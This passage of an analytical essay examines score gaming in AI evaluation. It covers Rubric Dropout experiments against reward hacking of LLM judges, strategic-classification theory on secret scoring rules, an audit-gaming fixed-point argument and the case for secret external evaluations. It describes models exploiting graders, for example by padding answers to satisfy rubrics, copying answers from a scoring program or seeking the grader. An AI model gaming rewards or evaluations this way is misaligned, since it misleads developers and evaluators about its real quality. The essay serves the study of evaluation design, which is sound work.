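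Here s is 1 if the judge accepts that the answer meets a criterion and 0 if not, w is the criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the criterion counts at this step and 0 if not. The training method compares 16 answers to the same prompt with each other, so the researchers used the same draw for all 16. They always kept at least three criteria.

GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward. Every 20 training steps, it also scored the model's answers to prompts from two other benchmarks, the hard part of HealthBench for medicine and ResearchQA for science. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gold judge, scored the same answers. It cost 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so the researchers didn't use it for training.

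Without dropout, the two judges' scores rose together at first and then diverged, as in the experiment by Gao and colleagues. In medicine, the gold score of the largest model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The table gives the average gold scores late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

| Domain and model size | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
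|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest gain was 7 points, for the 8B model in science. But dropout only slowed the decline. With about half of the criteria dropped, this model's gold score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The peaks were similar (69.8 with dropout and 67.5 without). A developer who could regularly check scores with the gold judge would have gained much more by stopping near the peak than by using dropout and continuing to train.

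Dropping about half of the criteria did not help the smallest model in medicine. With about 60% dropped, the largest model scored 0.5 points lower than without dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters in an answer.

Most of these numbers come from a single training run. Yang and colleagues repeated only one setting in the table, and the result gives reason for caution. With about half of the criteria dropped, the 4B model scored 26.2 in medicine in its first run, 3 points better than without dropout, but 23.1 in its second, no better than without dropout. This difference is larger than any of the medical gains in the table. The science result for the 8B model is more convincing because the gain was larger and both dropout rates produced it.

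The evidence is mostly against the idea that dropout helped only by slowing training. In science, the training judge gave the 8B model about the same score on the full training rubrics whether it was trained with dropout (95.7%) or without it (94.8%). Yang and colleagues also continued some runs until the model had seen every prompt twice, and dropout's advantage in gold score persisted.

Without dropout, the late science answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them reached the length limit. With about half of the criteria dropped, the 8B model did better on criteria that require substance. According to the gold judge, the share of criteria about comparisons that it met in science rose from 41.9% to 55.9%, and the share about awareness of the patient's context that it met in medicine rose from 31.3% to 44.0%.

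Even so, the training judge remained far too generous. With about half of the criteria dropped, it rated the 8B model's science answers 29.5 points higher than the gold judge did, compared with 37.2 points higher without dropout. Dropout changes which criteria count but not how the judge applies them. If the judge accepts vague answers on every criterion, the error appears in any subset the researchers draw.

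### When criteria repeat each other

Dropout also works less well when several criteria reward the same thing. One of the medical prompts asks at what age children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Three of its 16 criteria reward explaining that the injury becomes rare after about age five. If one or two of these drop out, the remaining ones still reward the same sentence.

Suppose r criteria repeat the same requirement (r here is the number of criteria, not risk aversion) and each drops out independently with probability f. The requirement disappears from the reward only if all of them drop out, which happens with probability f^r. With f at 0.5 and three criteria, this is 12.5%. If the three always dropped out together, the requirement would disappear with probability f, or 50%.

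Yang and colleagues found, in logged verdicts on a small set of science prompts, that independently dropping half of the criteria removed only about 20% of the variation in reward between answers. The remaining criteria mostly ranked the answers similarly.

The researchers therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a whole. Compared with independent dropout, this raised the late gold score by 1.5 to 2.2 points in science and 0.8 to 2.8 points in medicine. The 2.8-point gain comes from comparing only the later of two runs of each method on the 4B model. In the earlier runs, dropping whole groups scored 1.1 points lower than independent dropout, so the average gain for this model is less than a point.

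Comparing wording can also miss repetition, because two criteria can use different words and still reward the same trick. For instance, a long list of facts might satisfy both. A leaderboard that randomises its components would have the same problem if two of its coding tests rewarded the same kind of practice. Dropping one would leave most of the incentive for that practice in place.

Yang and colleagues also tested a method called POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the answers to a prompt differ. Its late gold score in medicine was 27.0, lower than without any intervention. They suspect it concentrated training on the criteria the model was already learning to game. This result again comes from a single run, and the run used a simplified version of the method.

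### Why noise can slow an exploit

Dropout and the coin toss both make the reward uncertain. The coin toss leads a risk-averse worker to plan ahead and even out the work to avoid a bad result. Dropout doesn't require the model to anticipate anything, because training makes answers more likely if they scored above the average for their prompt.

Yang and colleagues calculate what dropout does to an answer's lead over this average. Write a_k for the part of the lead that comes from criterion k, so that the total lead is the sum of all the a_k. If each criterion drops out independently with probability f, the lead has

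- an average of (1 − f) × the lead on the full rubric
- a variance of f × (1 − f) × the sum of the squares of the a_k.

Every answer's average score shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same, and the training method later rescales the rewards. Only the amount of noise differs between answers. Suppose one answer leads by 10 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of ten criteria. With f at 0.5, both leads average 5 points. The first lead is always either 0 or 10, so its standard deviation is 5 points, compared with 1.6 points for the second.

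Noisy rewards slow learning, so a model should take longer to learn a trick that satisfies a single criterion than to learn a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this only as an intuition, and their experiments don't establish that it is the cause.

Their calculation also leaves out the last step of the training method, which could matter. That step divides each lead by the spread of the rewards for that prompt. If 16 answers differ on only one criterion, that criterion is missing in half of the draws. In those draws all 16 rewards are equal, and the model learns nothing from the prompt. If the answers differ on ten criteria, almost every draw leaves some differences, and the division restores them to full size. Prompts whose answers differ on only one criterion would then have about half their usual influence, which would change the average direction of the training as well as its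 noise.

Neither effect penalises an exploit. An answer that games a criterion scores higher when that criterion counts and no lower when it doesn't, so a model that trains for long enough will probably still learn the exploit. This fits the science runs, in which the gold score fell more slowly with dropout but still fell a long way.

### Optimisers that don't mind risk

A risk-neutral optimiser corresponds to the first row of the worker's table, where r is 0 and all the work goes into the easier task. Reinforcement learning is usually risk-neutral because it maximises average reward. In the example of the AI assistant, effort spent on clarity raised the composite three times as much as effort spent on correctness. If each component counts half of the time, both gains halve on average and their ratio stays the same, so randomisation doesn't stop the system from compensating for weak components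 with easy ones.

Repeated draws weaken the economic argument even for someone who dislikes risk. If the employer splits the same total pay over ten coin tosses, good and bad luck partly cancel out, and the formula gives a gap between the tasks ten times as wide. For the worker with a risk aversion of 0.05, this is enough to make the harder task not worth doing. Rubric Dropout makes a new draw at every training step, so the rewards over a whole run come close to the average. The benefit that Yang and colleagues measured therefore has to come from how the model learns, not from risk aversion.

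A designer who wants balance from this kind of optimiser has to build it into the score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, for example, groups criteria that must be met together.

The people who develop AI models, by contrast, may well dislike risk. A company whose next funding round depends on a respectable result has good reason to avoid being weak on any component that might count. But if only first place brings customers, a company that is behind may prefer to gamble. In the model of Ederer and colleagues, a worker who enjoys risk would put everything into the easier task and hope that it is the one that counts, so a leaderboard that chooses components at random could make specialisation worse.

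Randomising would also make the ranking less reliable for readers of the leaderboard. Suppose one model scores 80 on coding and 60 on science, and another scores 60 and 80. An equal-weight average gives both 70, but counting only one randomly drawn component puts one of them 20 points ahead. Publishing every component score alongside the draw would let readers see that the lead was due to chance, though many would probably look only at the ranking.

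## Keeping the scoring rule secret

Drawing components at random lets chance affect the result. Organisers could avoid this by fixing the components and weights but keeping them secret. If only the test questions are private, a developer may still know that coding tests count for a third of the score. If the scoring rule is secret too, the developer has to guess which improvements will raise the score.

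Developers will guess the scoring rule, though, and their guesses affect how well the score works. Most of the theory on this comes from strategic classification, a branch of machine learning about people who change how they appear to a decision-maker to get a loan, a job or a school place.

### Applicants who respond to a rule

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. A school could use the number of books to predict which applicants will do well, but parents who knew the school did this could buy many books and leave them unread.

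In their model, a decision-maker publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting applicants. Each applicant then changes their features if acceptance is worth more to them than the change costs. The decision-maker wants to accept the applicants who were suitable before they changed anything.

Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 100, and those with a true score of at least 50 will repay. Applicants can inflate their scores, but the loan isn't worth inflating them by more than 20 points. If the lender publishes a threshold of 50, everyone with a true score of 30 or more gets a loan. If it publishes a threshold of 70, applicants between 50 and 70 inflate their scores to 70, and nobody below 50 finds it worthwhile to do the same. The lender then makes no mistakes even though everyone knows the rule, but applicants between 50 and 70 have to inflate their scores to get a loan they deserve.

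The lender needs to know roughly how much effort or money it takes to inflate a measure. Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to learn such rules for a broad class of cost functions, but also proved that for cost functions in general, even a nearly optimal rule can be too hard to compute. On spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, their method did better than a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little and the researchers had misjudged the spammers' cost function.

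They see secrecy as a poor alternative because details of a rule may leak and outsiders can often work it out from the decisions. Some regulations also require transparency. But they accept that a decision-maker may sometimes need secrecy to be accurate. If applicants could inflate their scores at will, for instance, no published threshold could separate good applicants from bad ones.

### When applicants guess wrong

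SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, keeps its formula secret, so campaigners asked the public to donate their data to help reconstruct it. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to argue that people respond to secrecy by learning the rule themselves. In the paper's model, people estimate the rule from examples of past applicants and decisions, then adjust their features to fit the estimate.

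They define the price of opacity as

(error rate when people respond to their estimate) − (error rate when people respond to the published rule)

The rule itself is the same in both cases. A positive price means that the decision-maker would do better to publish it.

Suppose the lender's applicants have true scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the lender hides the threshold of 70. Applicants infer from past decisions that it is 65. Those between 45 and 65 inflate their scores to 65, while those between 65 and 70 think they have already passed. The lender rejects both groups, including everyone between 50 and 70 who would have repaid. If applicants instead guess 75, those between 50 and 55 think they can't reach the threshold and don't try. The table shows the share of wrong decisions for a threshold of 70 and for one of 50, which makes no allowance for gaming.

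| Actual threshold | Published | Secret, applicants guess 5 too low | Secret, applicants guess 5 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0% | 20% | 5% |
| 50 | 20% | 0% | 15% |

With the threshold of 70, the price of opacity is 20 or 5 percentage points. A very small error in guessing the threshold can do as much damage as a larger one, because applicants who guess 69 also stop short of 70, and the lender again rejects everyone between 50 and 70.

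With the threshold of 50, secrecy helps, and the price of opacity is −20 points if applicants guess too low and −5 if they guess too high. The two rows differ because, as Ghalme and colleagues prove, hiding a given rule can only turn acceptances into rejections. An applicant who knows the rule will pass if doing so is worth the effort, so a wrong guess can't help. Secrecy therefore helps a lender whose published rule would accept too many people and hurts one that has already tightened its rule to allow for gaming.

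The same reasoning leads to their main theorem. Secrecy can correct only the mistakes that the published rule would have made. So if it changes the result for a share of people more than twice the published rule's error rate, more than half of those changes must be new mistakes, and secrecy raises the error rate.

They also simulated gaming with 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a lending platform. The simulated applicants could change six features, such as the loan amount and their available credit. When applicants had seen only a few past decisions, the price of opacity was about 9 percentage points, and the secret rule rejected roughly half of the qualified applicants whom the published rule would have approved. With 4,096 examples each, the price of opacity was still about 4 points. Applicants with few social connections were particularly disadvantaged because they had fewer examples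 to learn from. One would have got a loan if she had left her application alone, but nearly all her contacts had been turned down, and she was rejected because of the changes she made in response.

These results assume what Ghalme and colleagues call an optimistic firm, which designs its rule for people who know it but then hides it. They acknowledge that hiding the rule can help such a firm, and that a secret rule can even do better than the best published one. They also show that the usual guarantees return if the firm knows how people's estimates of its rule depend on the rule itself. But a firm that hides its rule usually has to guess what people believe about the rule.

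### Telling people part of the rule

A decision-maker can also publish part of a rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a technology company that tells job candidates to expect questions about lists and binary trees. In the paper's model, applicants share a belief about how likely each possible rule is. The decision-maker announces a set of rules that includes the real one, and applicants ignore the rules outside the set.

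In one of their examples, rescaled to scores from 0 to 100, a lender's applicants repay only if their true score is at least 95. Inflating a score is easier here, and applicants would add up to 50 points to be certain of a loan. Even the strictest possible threshold, 100, is too lenient if the lender publishes it, because everyone with a true score of 50 or more will reach it. The lender then decides correctly for only 55% of applicants.

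Now suppose the lender announces that the threshold is either 90 or 100, and applicants think 90 is nine times as likely. Going from 90 to 100 improves their chances by only 10 percentage points, which is enough to justify 5 points of inflation. Only applicants who start above 95 raise their scores to 100. The others stop at 90 or stay where they are, and the lender gets every decision right.

This shows that partial disclosure can beat full disclosure, but not that it beats saying nothing, because the applicants already believed that 90 and 100 were the only possibilities. To compare partial disclosure with silence, suppose they instead start out giving a threshold of 60 an 80% chance, 90 an 18% chance and 100 a 2% chance. If the lender says nothing, going up to 100 is worth only 1 point of inflation, so good applicants between 95 and 99 don't inflate their scores.

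| What the lender announces | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| The threshold is 100 | 55% |
| The threshold is 90 or 100 | 100% |
| Nothing | 96% |

The announcement works because it encourages the best applicants to make a small extra effort while leaving the others with a false hope of passing at 90. It would probably stop working once applicants noticed that nobody with a score of 90 ever got a loan. Applicants also have to take the announcement at face value, since a suspicious one might reason that a lender with a threshold of 90 would have had no reason to mention 100. The lender has to know what applicants believe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that finding the best announcement is computationally hard for arbitrary beliefs but manageable for some simple ones.

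### Responding to last year's rule

Universities often publish the cutoffs they used in earlier years, and applicants prepare for those. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study the case where people know every past rule but not the current one. People arrive one at a time, and the decision-maker learns after each decision whether it was right and can then change the rule.

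In their model, people respond to a weighted average of past rules. Each rule has γ times the weight of the rule that followed it, where γ is between 0 and 1, so the most recent rule has the largest weight. With γ = 0.9 and a long history, the three most recent rules, from newest to oldest, have weights of 10%, 9% and 8.1%. The closer γ is to 1, the longer people keep responding to old rules.

Suppose applicants can present themselves in way A or way B. A university has accepted only A for many years, then learns that it should accept only B and switches. After n rounds of the new rule, B has a weight of 1 − 0.9^n in people's average. This weight first exceeds one half after seven rounds, so the university wrongly rejects the first seven good applicants, who still choose A. If it had published the new rule, they would all have chosen B. With γ = 0.99 instead of 0.9, it would wrongly reject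 the first 69.

Shao, Xie and Yang prove that hiding the current rule can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by a factor on the order of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9. The factor can't keep growing when there are only a few candidate rules, because a cautious decision-maker can limit its mistakes to roughly the number of candidates.

The other factor, k_in, is the largest number of starting profiles from which people can arrive at the same final profile, counting that profile itself. If applicants of 20 different kinds can all make their applications look alike, k_in is 20. Suppose the decision-maker wrongly rejects one of them. In the standard model, people who know they can't pass stay as they are, so the decision-maker learns from the mistake which kind of applicant the rule should have accepted. People who are guessing the rule may change their profile anyway, and the decision-maker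 then learns only that it wrongly rejected one of the 20 kinds. In the worst case, this multiplies the number of mistakes by about k_in.

The proof that the k_in factor is unavoidable covers people who remember only the latest rule (γ close to 0). The factor can arise even with a published rule if rejected applicants move around for no reason, so it depends more on what people do when they can't pass than on secrecy. The guarantee for Shao, Xie and Yang's best method includes both factors, but they prove only that each is unavoidable in some situations, not that their product is.

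These results assume a worst-case sequence of applicants, a decision-maker who never randomises, and a rule that would have made no mistakes if everyone had known it. The method for the 1/(1 − γ) factor is still quite practical. It keeps each rule in place until that rule has made several mistakes (12 for γ = 0.9), which gives people time to catch up. A leaderboard that changes its rule often and without notice doesn't give them that time.

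### How far AI developers resemble applicants

Of these assumptions, the one that people respond to past rules probably fits AI best. Developers plan training months ahead, when the current version of an index may not exist yet, and a model's training text can describe only earlier versions. But a leaderboard's organisers, unlike the decision-maker in the theoretical model, don't find out after each entry how good the AI model really was.

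The sudden jump in the price of opacity applies less well to a leaderboard without a pass mark. The jump happened because applicants stopped just short of a threshold, whereas a developer who slightly misjudges a leaderboard's weights loses a few points at most. A similar jump could occur where a score decides whether a company may release a model, or where a strict rubric gives no credit for an answer that almost meets a criterion.

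In these models, gaming also has no effect on the true goal. Inflating a credit score doesn't make anyone more likely to repay, but training an AI model on programming problems may well make it a better programmer. If developers know that the score covers programming, many of their efforts to raise it will be useful. Keeping the rule secret can discourage this work along with the gaming.

Secrecy is also more attractive when gaming is easy. The lender with a threshold of 70 could publish it because gaming was expensive for bad applicants. Some AI exploits, such as making answers longer to raise a judge's score, take almost no effort once a developer has found them. The organisers may then have no rule they can publish that still separates good models from bad ones.

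Loan applicants usually apply once and learn from their friends, whereas developers can submit many models and study their own scores. Large companies should therefore be able to estimate a secret rule better than small ones. Ghalme and colleagues found the same inequality among borrowers.

AI systems differ most from the applicants in these models during training, when they can game a rule without any idea of what it is. If developers compute a system's rewards from secret criteria, each reward carries some information about those criteria, and training moves the system towards whatever the criteria favour, so hiding the rubric's text does little. Secrecy helps more when developers use the score only for evaluation, although an agent may still look for the grader or guess how it works.

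### Can someone game every published audit?

Alpay and Alakkad (2025) use computability theory to make a much more sweeping argument in *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency*. They claim that for any published audit, there is a program that passes it while violating its purpose. An audit here means a procedure that takes a program's code, always finishes, and returns either "pass" or "fail".

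Alpay and Alakkad use Kleene's recursion theorem from 1938, which implies that a programmer can write a program that has access to its own complete code. The gaming program runs the audit on its own code. If the result is "pass", it does something harmful that the audit can't detect. If the result is "fail", it behaves well. Alpay and Alakkad reason that the program can't fail, because it would then behave well, and a program that behaves well would pass. It therefore passes and does harm.

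This last step doesn't follow, because the audit evaluates a program's code and can fail a program that would have behaved well. For example, an audit could pass only one simple program, which prints "hello" and stops. Nobody could game this audit even if its code were public, though it would be useless in practice.

The theorem excludes this case by assuming that at least one program violates the true goal but "might pass the audit". If "might pass" means that the program does pass, the assumption contains the conclusion, and the proof doesn't need the recursion theorem. If it means something weaker, the proof has a gap. Other parts of the paper are also rough, and another proof contains the words "I need to recall carefully".

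The construction does prove the more modest claim that every audit of this kind must either pass some bad program or fail some good one. The constructed program does harm if it passes the audit and behaves well if it fails, so the audit is wrong about it either way. Auditors who want to avoid being gamed can be strict and accept that they will fail some good programs.

The proof applies to secret audits as well as published ones. The gaming program contains a copy of the audit, and that program exists as a mathematical object even if nobody knows enough to write it. Publication matters only to a person who wants to write the program. Alpay and Alakkad say that their construction relies on transparency and treat it as a formal argument for withholding part of an evaluation. Withholding part of an evaluation makes sense as practical advice, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

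Training also might not find such a program, even though one exists. A language model would need an exact copy of the audit, access to its own billions of parameters, and a way to run the audit on them. Training proceeds in small steps that raise the reward, and a partly built version of this mechanism would probably earn no more reward than having none of it. Skalse and colleagues made a similar point about proxies that are hackable in theory. The exploits that developers have found in AI systems are much simpler, such as copying the answer from the scoring program, and the theorem doesn't show how common those are.

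### The case for secret evaluations

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, make a more practical case for secrecy. Outside evaluators who test a company's AI system for risks have obvious reasons to hide their test questions, some of which may contain dangerous information. Bucknall and colleagues argue that these evaluators sometimes have reason to hide their methods and metrics as well.

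Bucknall and colleagues' main example is the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in some of the company's cars used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect an official emissions test. Outside the test, it weakened the emission controls. These signals matched the published test procedure exactly, and Bucknall and colleagues suggest that Volkswagen couldn't have written such precise software without knowing the procedure in detail. AI developers don't need software to detect a test, because they usually know when one is taking place and control the system throughout.

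However, Volkswagen exploited the test conditions, not the definition of the score. Regulators could have published exactly how they measured emissions and still varied the driving conditions unpredictably. For AI systems, this supports hiding a test's inputs and timing more than hiding the metric.

Their other example does concern the metric. A developer who knows that an evaluator will measure only the share of true cases a classifier catches can raise that share while letting the classifier's other results get worse. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 requests to a chatbot are harmful. A filter that blocks all 1,000 catches 100% of the harmful ones but also blocks 900 harmless ones. Secrecy might prevent this, but so would a published score that also counts the harmless requests blocked. Secrecy is more useful when the evaluators can't list in advance all the ways to game a metric.

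Evaluators would also struggle to maintain secrecy, because a company can record any tests that run on its servers. Bucknall and colleagues found that most proposals for secure audits protect only the company. One proposal requires the company to read and approve all the auditor's code. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary, cryptography or special hardware could protect both sides, but the technical methods are at an early stage.

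Secrecy also hinders the evaluators. After ARC (now METR) audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues answer that companies could provide much of this help by giving evaluators more access and information. They also suggest an accreditation scheme to keep evaluators accountable, with more secrecy for tests that involve national security than for others.

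### When disclosure leads to gaming

Lawyers have argued about secrecy and gaming for years, mostly over decisions about people. The FBI has refused to discuss its phone-tracking equipment in court because criminals might learn to evade it, and the New York police used a similar argument against handing over data on whom they stop and search. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, consider such claims overblown. Whether disclosure leads to harmful gaming depends, in their view, on three conditions:

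- how loosely the proxies are tied to what the decision should ideally depend on
- how easily people can change those proxies
- whether the changes lead to wrong decisions.

Someone who wants to game a credit score usually can't falsify the data, so they have to change the behaviour the data record. Changing it may be too difficult or expensive, and with a complicated algorithm it may be hard to tell which change would help. Even a successful change can be harmless. A borrower who starts paying bills on time to raise a score has become a better borrower, and another borrower's change might correct a mistake the algorithm would have made about them. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that decision-makers can usually disclose a good deal without causing harmful gaming, and that the debate should be about which details to publish.

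AI developers meet the second condition much more easily than borrowers do. They can retrain a model or rewrite its instructions, and a complicated rule is less of an obstacle when they can try many versions and keep the one that scores best. The conclusion that gaming is rare therefore doesn't apply to AI evaluation, but the three conditions still help in deciding what to publish.

The medical models trained on rubrics met all three. The rubrics contained little about errors, the models could easily make their answers longer, and a score based on those answers would have ranked a less accurate model above a more accurate one. By contrast, suppose an index's published rules reward models for not inventing answers. Developers can respond by training models to say "I don't know" when they can't answer, which is what users want. A model could overdo this and refuse questions it could have answered,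 but an accuracy component would then lower its score. Publishing these two components together seems fairly safe, while publishing the test questions would let a model memorise the answers.

### Who else benefits from secrecy

Organisers may also keep a rule secret for self-interested reasons. Cofone and Strandburg point out that decision-makers often control how easy their algorithms are to game. They can respond to the risk of gaming by finding better proxies or by keeping poor ones secret. Secrecy may be easier for them even if it is worse for everyone else.

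*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), a law journal article, argues that worries about gaming and trade secrets, which decision-makers often use to justify opacity, can also mask self-serving behaviour. In a principal-agent problem, one party acts on behalf of another but has interests of its own and often knows more.

A composite score makes such behaviour easy. In the earlier example, one model scores 80 on coding and 60 on science, the other scores the reverse, and they tie at 70 with equal weights. If the organisers secretly give coding a weight of 0.55, the first model wins by 71 to 69. They could defend this choice, but nobody can question it while the weights are secret. This matters most when the organisers also sell data or services to the companies they rank.

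Organisers could reduce the problem by keeping the rule secret only temporarily. They could publish a digital fingerprint of the weights before the evaluation and the weights themselves afterwards, as Cruz and Aji propose for the questions of a sealed exam. Developers then couldn't tune their models to the weights in advance, and organisers couldn't change the weights after seeing the results. Organisers would have to publish the fingerprint before knowing how the entries performed on each component, or they could still choose weights that favoured a particular entry. They would also need new weights for each round.
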